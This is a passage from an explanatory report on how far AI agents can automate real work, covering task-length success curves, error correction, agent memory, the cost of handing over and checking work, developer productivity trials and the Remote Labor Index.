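In the MIT data, an AI that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks. With the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, it would succeed on 34%. If the ten-hour task were ten independent one-hour tasks that all had to go right, the figure would be 0.6^10, or 0.6%. So the long tasks in the MIT study did not take people longer because they were chains of steps in which any one failure would ruin the whole task.

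Mertens and colleagues call their result a rising tide, because AI gets better at short and long tasks at the same time. METR's steeper curve is closer to a crashing wave, in which AI goes quickly from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at them.

Some of the obvious explanations for the difference don't work. METR's slope stays steep even without its shortest tasks, some of which take only seconds. Errors in the MIT raters' reports of how long tasks take would flatten that study's curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Subject matter doesn't explain it either, since the MIT curve for computer and mathematical work is almost as flat as the average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes but get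 steadily harder after that, and most of the MIT tasks are in that later range, at one to ten hours.

A better explanation is that the AI had much less to do in the MIT study. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the model wrote a single reply of no more than 700 words. It did not open files, use other software or talk to anyone. If a report takes an analyst a week because the figures have to be collected from six departments, an AI that gets the figures in its prompt skips most of that work, so human time is a poor guide to how many steps the AI has to take. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to screen out tasks where a language model would save less than 10% of the time, which excluded many of the tasks that AI can't do at all.

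Grading probably matters too. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR's tasks, such as finding a particular bug, are more deterministic. One wrong line can make a program fail an automatic test, while a memo with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send. In the terms used earlier, a memo's quality is closer to a sum of its parts and a program's is closer to a product. But human graders are not always more lenient. METR found that agents' performance on software tasks dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Raters who only read a memo may also miss an error that would show up when someone acted on it.

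METR's curve is therefore the better guide to long projects with tools and connected steps, while the MIT curve is better for single documents written from complete information. Mertens warns in Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

A flat curve also has a drawback for employers, because cutting work into small pieces doesn't help much when the AI is not much more reliable on short tasks than on long ones. In the MIT study, which covered models released up to the third quarter of 2025, even the leading models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about five minutes. Newer models do better at every length, and the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

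### When errors do not compound

The formula p^n assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but an agent can run its code, see that it fails and try again. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, tests catch nine out of ten mistakes, and the agent fixes all of those. Only 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though the agent's first attempts are no better. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and most of the work is making mistakes and repairing them.

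But repair works only if something reveals the mistake. An agent that misunderstands what the client wants may write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its program will pass all of them.

People may be better at recovering from mistakes. Ord noticed that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested better correction of earlier failures as a possible explanation, but he also pointed out that a mixture of strong and weak testers could produce the same pattern, because the strong ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

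An AI may also fail a long task because of a single hard part, as the researcher Jacob Hilton proposed in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. In Hilton's model, an AI succeeds at a task if it can do the hardest subtask, and a longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include one that is too hard. The success rate is h/(h + t), where h is the AI's horizon and t is the task's length. This is METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an AI would succeed 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the half-life model. METR's data fit this fairly well, with β between about 0.7 and 1.1 for the AI models that Hilton checked. If Hilton is right, extra checking would help less than the half-life model suggests, because an agent that can't do the hard part usually can't fix it either. Hilton regards both models as incomplete, and expects longer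 tasks to have both more subtasks and harder ones.

Failures also cluster in particular tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar pattern across METR's data. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

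When errors are concentrated in some projects, the success rate falls differently with project length. Suppose the AI makes no errors on half of all projects and makes an error in 2% of steps on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of projects succeed at 100 steps, compared with 37% if every project had a 1% error rate. At 200 steps, the figures are 51% and 13%. After a few hundred steps, almost all the surviving projects are easy ones, so the failure rate seems to fall as the work goes on, although it is constant within each project.

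Zhao argues that a horizon curve can't establish Ord's revised conclusion, because the same curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs provide more information. Under some strong assumptions, Zhao's analysis of five leading models on METR's older tasks counts against a constant or falling rate. On the newer tasks, the answer depends on how METR got the human times. Zhao adds that human time may just be a loose measure of difficulty, and that settling the matter would require testing the same task at several lengths.

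Clustered failures are useful to a firm that can tell which tasks the agent does reliably. If an agent averages 50% but always succeeds on a third of the work, the firm could hand over that third and keep the rest. Running the agent again on the tasks it always fails would achieve nothing. But a firm with a new project every week has no past runs to show which tasks are reliable, so it still has to check all of the agent's work.

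### Average and dependable performance

Clustered failures are less reassuring if they occur in work that looks easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants.

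If the models had always failed the same few families and always passed the others, the two figures would have been the same. Instead, many of the errors were intermittent. The five models could solve every family when allowed several tries, but they didn't succeed every time. An employer can't avoid such failures by keeping certain tasks away from the AI. These small errors also add up. If a process had 20 independent steps and the AI got each right 97% of the time, the whole process would go right only 54% of the time.

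These questions overstate how often AI fails at simple things, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. An agent that reads figures from scanned invoices is therefore more likely to make such errors than one that gets the same figures as text, and more reasoning may not catch them.

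## What do workers know that a task description leaves out?

In the MIT study, every prompt contained all the information that the AI needed, but instructions at work rarely do. Suppose the company with the payment system hires a new engineer, sets up an AI agent, and gives both the same brief: "Refunds take five days. Get that down to two by the end of the month." Both can read the code and the company's documents. Neither can deliver a usable result without finding out several other things:

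| What the brief leaves out | How the new employee finds out | How the AI agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the five days start at the customer's request or at approval | Asks the manager | Asks too, if it notices the ambiguity |
| Why refunds wait for a nightly batch | Hears from a colleague that an accountant checks the batch every morning | Finds an old message about it, or asks before removing the delay |
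| Who has to approve changes that move money | Sees the head of finance stop a colleague's change | Looks up who approved earlier changes, if the company kept records |
| What a good apology to a waiting customer sounds like | Reads colleagues' emails and watches how they react to a draft | Imitates past emails, then needs someone to react |
| Which fixes tend to fail at the end of the month | Gets one wrong and remembers it | Gets one wrong and needs a note that it will find again |

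The agent may well be ahead on the first day, since it can read years of messages in an hour and a new employee would get some of this wrong too. The employee's advantage appears with the second and third briefs.

The brief leaves out three kinds of knowledge. The first is skill that nobody can fully put into words, such as how to judge an apology. The second is local facts that nobody wrote down, such as the accountant's morning check and the finance head's veto. The third is knowing which fixes fail, which comes from months on the same job.

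### Skills nobody can state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state. People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to explain how. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In 2014, David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the problem this posed for automation, which was that people could not program what they could not state, even if they found it easy to do. The nonroutine tasks in the 2003 model were of this kind.

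Machine learning removed the need for stated rules. Developers collect examples, such as scans paired with diagnoses, and adjust a model until its diagnoses match the recorded ones as closely as possible. No radiologist has to explain what a tumor looks like. But the developers need a record of people using the skill, and some way to tell good results from bad ones. A skill with millions of recorded examples and clear outcomes can now be easy to automate even if nobody can describe it.

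A few good example emails in the agent's instructions may be enough for it to write the apology, because language models already write fluently. The agent could save those examples in memory for next time. If the company has thousands of past emails and customers' reactions to them, it could also use them to train a model further. None of these methods guarantees that the agent will recognize when it has written a bad apology.

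Mollick (2026) describes a case like this in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard 1941 literature course in an engaging way. He thought the work it did would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. However, the first version was a joyless website with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The AI fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them on its own. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the AI's taste or the instructions. Either way, someone had to look at the result and say what was wrong with it. Research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments worth pursuing, is partly knowledge of this kind.

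### Local facts nobody wrote down

The accountant's morning check is easy to understand once someone mentions it. An AI agent can use the fact as soon as it is in the instructions, and can store it in memory for later. The agent can also learn about the check from recorded work if it comes up in somebody's messages. Further training is a poor fit because the fact is specific to one company, which would have to retrain the model whenever its procedures changed.

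Even facts that someone wrote down can be hard to find. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports an Anthropic test with 25 questions about company documents. Claude Opus 5 met 53% of the grading criteria when it could search the documents, and 61% when it also had a wiki of linked notes about them. Even with the wiki, it missed more than a third of the criteria. The test is also weak evidence that the wiki helped, because it had only 25 questions, and the wiki brought no clear benefit on another task where finding a single document was usually enough.

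Outdated facts can also do more harm than missing ones. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that added notes but never removed any scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. If the head of finance leaves, a note naming that person as the approver could send the refund project to the wrong office.

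### The continual-learning argument

Continual learning means getting better from experience after the initial training has ended. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that the lack of it would keep AI from replacing most office workers. The argument has three premises:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
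2. Language models don't improve this way. They can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but lose them when it ends.
3. Written instructions cannot make up for the loss.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even with more data on every task. The models could already do many tasks passably. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, rated the results 5 out of 10, and still paid a person to do the work.

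Patel supported the third premise by imagining a saxophone teacher who lets a student try once, sends that student away after the first mistake, and gives written advice to the next one. No student would learn to play this way. The coding agent Claude Code had a related problem. After compressing a long session into a summary, it would undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

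The saxophone comparison works best for skills that the model lacks. An experienced saxophonist can do a lot with a written note such as "slower in the second verse", and Mollick's corrections worked like that. The comparison is much less convincing for the accountant's morning check, which can be described in one sentence.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the first premise in a reply to the essay. He wrote that for most useful tasks, something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding AI back. At the time, agents could not match what a software engineer could do in three hours. They can now do much longer tasks, so the inability to learn may be a larger part of what still holds them back than it was when Patel wrote.

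Patel's conclusion also assumes that one person can't look after many machines the way the weavers did. An editor who knows a podcast's style might correct AI drafts for ten similar podcasts.

Patel also expected AI to become far more valuable once it could learn at work, because copies of one model could pool what they learn in different jobs. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* replied that AI had the same chance of doing so by the end of 2028, because it would by then be speeding up AI research.

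### Longer context and better memory

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the tokens, or pieces of text, available to a model when it produces output. With a long enough context, an agent could in principle have six months of work available, including every correction it had received.

In practice, too much text in an agent's context can make it perform worse. In 2025, Anthropic gave agents a memory tool and cleared old material from their context, which improved results on an internal test of multi-step search by 39%. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found agents less reliable in sessions that never reset. When agents in Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gained new tools, skills or helper agents, their performance on tasks they had already solved fell by up to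 34.7%. Giving the refund agent access to more of the company's software might therefore make it worse at refunds.

Memory systems avoid some of this by storing notes outside the model and loading only a few at a time. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions to organize notes and correct mistakes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on that research, gives an example from the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap. During dreaming, it compared the note with the log of what had happened and corrected the note. It later got past that part of the game.

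Newer models are also better at choosing what to write down. Claude Sonnet 3.7 created 413 memory files in 10,000 steps of the game and won one badge. Fable 5 kept only 9 files, mostly plans and rules it had tested, and won four. Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are better players in general, so memory explains only part of the difference.

A benchmark called Continual-ARC measures more directly what an agent has learned. Puzzles return after a while with new inputs, and the agent is penalized for each wrong answer or demonstration, so a useful memory should lower the penalty the second time. According to *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the results, three agent systems avoided almost none of the penalty that learning could have prevented when they chose their own notes, but between 17% and 62% of it when told to keep one working program per puzzle.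 Retrieval can also fail. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six notes before seeing the next puzzle. It loaded the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available.

These results weaken Patel's second premise, because agents can now carry lessons from one session to the next. But in Continual-ARC, someone had to tell the agents what kind of lesson to keep, which a good employee usually works out alone.

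It may be better for agents not to summarize their logs at all. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that agents searching their own complete logs beat specialized memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing when the model was strong. Kumar wrote for Hatchery, a company with a commercial interest in agent software, but the idea answers Patel's complaint about Claude Code. An agent that keeps the whole log can still find the reason for an improvement, if somebody stated it at the time.

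AI has also become much better at discovering unstated rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions that the player has to work out by trying things. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 when it could carry its own notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a better system around the same model. But a game reacts to every move, while the refund agent might not find out that a fix has failed until the end of the month.

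### Training on recorded work

Unlike notes, further training can change the model itself. Greenblatt argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. This resembles reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. On this view, AI differs from people only in degree. It is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples to learn the same lesson, but it is improving at both. Froger and colleagues have tried something similar. Voss reports that training agents on sequences of tasks made them more reliable in continuous operation, and that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training.

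AI companies mostly teach skills in advance instead, using simulated offices and software. In an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. But the training may pay off even if it is a very inefficient way to learn, because a company can train a model to use spreadsheets once and sell that skill to millions of customers. The method is much less attractive for teaching one company's refund procedures.

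Recordings of people at work might capture more of what is specific to a job. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI expects to train AI on recordings of professionals' daily work, and that other firms are trying to collect data in workplaces. The recordings would show an engineer leaving the nightly batch alone, but not necessarily why. They would be more useful for skills that people demonstrate often than for rare decisions whose results arrive months later.

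Farboodi and colleagues model how far this could go. A worker produces a units of a task, and a machine produces b(D), where D is the data available for that task. If w is the wage and r the rent for a machine, firms automate the task when

r / b(D) < w / a

Firms automate a task when a machine makes each unit more cheaply than a worker does. In this model, doing a task creates data about it, which makes machines more productive. Complementarity between tasks can hurt workers in the long run. If every task is necessary, the economy has to keep doing the ones with little data, so data about them builds up until machines can do them cheaply too.

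Automation may be fast at first, but the last tasks take a long time. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks as a power of time. If the share were inversely proportional to time and took 10 years to fall to 10%, it would take 100 years to fall to 1%. (If firms keep adding machines, the model predicts explosive growth.) Machines could do these last tasks, but people keep them because they do them more cheaply.

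## What does it cost to hand work to AI, check it and reorganize around it?

A machine can do a task more cheaply than a person and still be the more expensive choice, because someone has to hand over the task and check the result. Suppose the engineer working on refunds asks an AI agent to write code to speed them up. The engineer has to specify what the code should do and what it must leave alone, such as the accountant's morning check. The agent also needs access to the relevant files. The engineer then has to read the finished code and decide whether to trust it with customers' money. This extra work is a coordination cost, and if it takes the engineer longer than writing the code would, the agent isn't worth using.

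### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Demirer, Horton, Immorlica, Lucier and Shahidi, shows how this cost depends on the order of the work. In the model, each attempt by the AI at a step costs a person c minutes for instructions and checking. If the AI succeeds with probability q and the person keeps asking until it does, the step takes c/q minutes of the person's time on average. The person can also let the AI do several steps in a row and check only the last result. A chain of k steps then takes

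c / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

minutes. Making the chain longer doesn't add a check, but the whole chain is less likely to come out right, because the probabilities multiply as in O-ring production.

Here is an example with invented times. The refund project has five steps, and AI is good at three of them: tidying the old code, writing the new code and writing tests. Each takes the engineer 60 minutes by hand, and the AI gets each right 90% of the time. The other two steps are deciding which delay to remove and which customers should get faster refunds first. Each takes the engineer 30 minutes, and the AI gets each right only 30% of the time. Instructing the AI and checking its result together take 20 minutes, whether it does one step or several in a row.

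The project takes 240 minutes by hand. If the engineer makes a decision after each of the first two coding steps, the decisions separate the three coding steps, so each needs its own check. The coding then takes 3 × 20/0.9, or 67 minutes, and the project takes 127. If the engineer makes both decisions first, the AI can do all the coding as one chain with a single check, which takes 20/0.9³, or 27 minutes. The project then takes 87 minutes, although the AI is no better at any of the three steps.

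The next table shows how the total changes as the AI gets better at the decisions, if the engineer always picks the fastest arrangement:

| AI's success rate at each decision | Decisions between coding steps | Both decisions first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or less | 127 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 50% | 94 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 65% | 65 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 100% | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |

At 65%, the engineer is still slightly faster at the decisions, since handing one over by itself would take 31 minutes on average. But giving the AI all five steps as one chain is fastest, because keeping a decision would break the chain and add another check. An improvement from 0% to 30% saves no time, while a similar improvement from 30% to 65% halves the time in the first column.

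The February 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* compares lecturing with tutoring, which would have the same exposure score but don't benefit equally from AI. A lecturer prepares research, slides and examples in one block before the lecture, so AI can do all of them and the lecturer can check the result once. A tutor does similar tasks between questions to a student, and has little to gain from handing them over one by one.

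Demirer and colleagues also found signs of chaining in real work. They combined exposure scores with Anthropic's data on which tasks AI carries out. They took the order of the steps from business processes documented by practitioners and from sequences generated by a language model. AI did neighboring steps more often than expected by chance, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI when it also did the steps next to them. AI did a smaller share of the work when the steps suited to it were more scattered. These are correlations, and they may arise because neighboring steps use the same software or data.

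The model understates how hard it often is to hand work over. It assumes that the final check catches every failure and takes no longer for a long chain of steps than for a single step. The paper acknowledges the second simplification, and notes that chaining is still worthwhile if each extra step adds less work to the check than doing that step separately would take. The model also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, although agents often fail the same task every time.

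### What checking costs in software

In early 2025, working with AI could take more time than it saved, even for experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They did 246 tasks in large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average, and AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

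The formula for a single step shows how AI can slow someone down even if it writes code instantly. Tasks in the trial took two hours on average. If instructions and checking took 70 minutes per attempt and half the attempts succeeded (both figures are invented), a task would take an average of 140 minutes with AI. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, so checking may explain only part of it. They also warned that the result might not hold for later models or in other settings.

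The trial is now mostly of historical interest because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable for a separate reason.

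Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join a trial in which they would have to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose ten tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time, but if developers hold back those four tasks, the trial would find no saving.

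METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates, though it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred some developers. A reanalysis of the data, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), is consistent with this. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind they were holding back.

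Timing individual tasks has also become less informative, because some developers run several agents at once and do unrelated work while they wait. A developer with four agents might take longer on each task but finish more in a day. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

Automatic tests could save much of the work of checking if they caught the problems a person would catch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests that they miss a lot. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade AI's solutions to real problems from open-source software. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would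 have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

The "about half" figure is already adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. The study was harder for AI than real work would be, because the models came out between 2024 and late 2025 and had one attempt each, while a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

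Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a test written for one solution may reject another that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's study, where maintainers looked at some of the changes that had failed the tests and found valid code for only one of 27 problems.

Newer models do better, but they still fall well short of what maintainers want. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning problems from their own projects into tests of whether a change is good enough to accept. Some criteria cover things the instructions leave out, such as fixing the same bug wherever else it occurs. A solution earns points for each criterion it meets, but scores zero if it fails any essential one.

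The best model at launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score is an average of points, so it does not mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the model's changes. But no solution can earn more than full marks, so at least about half of its solutions must have met every essential criterion.

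Scores on such tests can rise quickly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version of the benchmark in June. On that version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These scores are not comparable with scores on the second version, which has larger tasks and higher standards.

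### Reorganizing the work

An agent that writes good code is of little use to a company until it can work in the company's systems. Somebody has to connect the agent to the payment records, decide which ones it may read or change, and be able to withdraw that permission. The company remains responsible if the agent pays the wrong customer, so it may want an engineer to approve every change, even if the engineer almost never finds a mistake.

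Changing the order of the work can be just as hard. In the five-step example, making both decisions first saved 40 minutes. In a real company, the finance and support teams might have to agree before they have seen any code, even though they are used to commenting on a draft.

Passing work between people also has a cost, which in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* depends on where the work is divided. A finished design is much easier to hand over than a half-finished one. The cost of interrupting work can keep small, simple tasks in highly paid jobs. A university could pay someone less than a professor to wipe the board, but interrupting the lecture for that would cost more than it saved. For the same reason, AI that can do a few minutes of work in the middle of someone's task may not be worth using.

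Reorganization takes time and money, which can make a useful technology look like a failure at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology, such as electricity or computers, also has to invest in training and new procedures. Productivity statistics include the hours workers spend on this but mostly omit the value of the resulting skills and procedures. Measured productivity therefore dips, then rises later when the firm benefits from these investments.

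Suppose 100 people at the payment company handle 1,000 refund requests a day. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the process around AI, the company handles 900, and measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new process then lets everyone work 30% faster, the company handles 1,300 a day once those ten return. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI had made the company less productive.

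Demirer and colleagues say their model helps explain the J-curve, but it explains only the long period of little gain and the later jump, not the initial dip. Firms in the model always choose the cheapest arrangement, so better AI never raises their costs. The J-curve does make weak productivity figures soon after adoption poor evidence against AI. But it is also easy to misuse as an excuse, because a technology that will never raise productivity can look the same in its first few years.

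### Which costs fall as AI improves

Better models should need fewer attempts, and they should need shorter instructions as they improve at inferring what users want and respecting unstated constraints. Cognition reports that models still struggle with both, so people have to step in. But in the chaining model, even a perfect AI would take c minutes of a person's time. The refund project would go from 240 minutes to 20, and the engineer could save more time only by giving shorter instructions or checking less carefully.

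Whether the engineer can skip the check depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a check costs $30 and catches every mistake. If a mistake costs $1,000, checking is worthwhile when the AI gets more than 3% of results wrong. If a mistake costs $100,000, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.03%. The same improvement in AI can therefore make it reasonable to stop checking help pages but not payments.

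The company also has to know the error rate, and AI can become reliable enough to work unchecked well before the company has good evidence that it is. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%, the company would need about 100 independent results in a row without a mistake. For 0.03%, it would need about 10,000. A small firm might never collect that many, and it may have to start again when it switches to a new model.

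Better models do less to reduce the costs of getting permission and settling who is responsible. An AI can draft a new approval procedure in seconds, but the head of finance still has to accept it. These costs may fall as companies gain experience and rules change.

However, a second AI can do some of the checking, and it saves more time if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the row of the table where AI gets 65% of decisions right, the full chain succeeds on only 31% of attempts, so the engineer has to check more than three attempts on average to get a good one. Suppose a second AI reviews each attempt first, never rejects a good one, and sends nine out of ten bad ones back for another try. The engineer's time then falls from 65 minutes to 24. If the reviewer makes many of the same mistakes as the first AI and catches only half the bad attempts, the time still falls to 42 minutes.

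AI reviewers can already find problems that experts have missed. When Cognition was preparing its benchmark, an AI agent found a security flaw in a solution that an open-source project had published. People then reviewed the finding before reporting it to the maintainers. Such reviews still take human time, but confirming a flaw is usually faster than searching for one.

Workflows that use only AI could remove most of the remaining handoffs, because agents can pass each other complete records of their work at any hour. The February version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* suggests that tutoring might gain little from AI until an AI tutor can handle the whole lesson. Jobs that seem safe because the steps suited to AI are scattered could therefore change suddenly. People would still have to say what they want at the start and accept the result at the end, but one person might do that for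 many projects.

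## How much complete work can AI agents do in late 2026?

Freelance platforms already work roughly this way, with a client describing a project at the start and accepting or rejecting the result at the end. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mostly from freelance projects.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects in 23 fields, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, and the work was worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took over 100 hours.

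Each project consists of a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They forgive minor flaws in the AI's version if the professional's version has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

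In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 6 of 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

On July 6, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's figure of 15.8% is better because it matches 38 of 240 projects, while no whole number of projects gives 16.1%. The two figures differ by less than one project, which matters less than chance in a test this small. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 would run from about 12% to 21%.

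AI companies have released stronger models since July, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best agents can probably do more than this by now. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page in its benchmark directory, still lists old scores in the low single digits. Epoch AI has not judged the benchmark's quality because it lacks the information to do so.

Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. In the 2025 tests, agents spent an average of $2.34 on a project, and one of the main setups stopped them after an hour by default. In July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run) and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, but did not publish how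 much of the increase came from the models.

### Where the agents succeed and fail

Many of the failures in 2025 were basic. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written comments from about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some submissions had more than one problem. For example, agents delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes, or drew a house that looked different from each angle. They did best at editing audio, making images, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

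The projects the agents completed were also cheaper than average. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

The faults in the July 2026 examples were sometimes harder to see. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were not professional work. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which a client would discover only by opening the model.

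An AI judge may not notice that a project has failed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human judges. On two newer models, the same judge passed more than twice as many projects as people did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%.

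The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging the work properly requires opening it in professional software and using that software well, which is still difficult for AI agents. The AI judge is therefore an example of a reviewer that shares the weaknesses of the AI whose work it checks. But it ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, so it is still useful for comparing agents.

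The human judges have limits too. They agreed with each other 94% of the time in the original study, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as AI work improves. The researchers also checked all the work that the judges had accepted, and reviewed 50 random projects and found no acceptable work that the judges had rejected.

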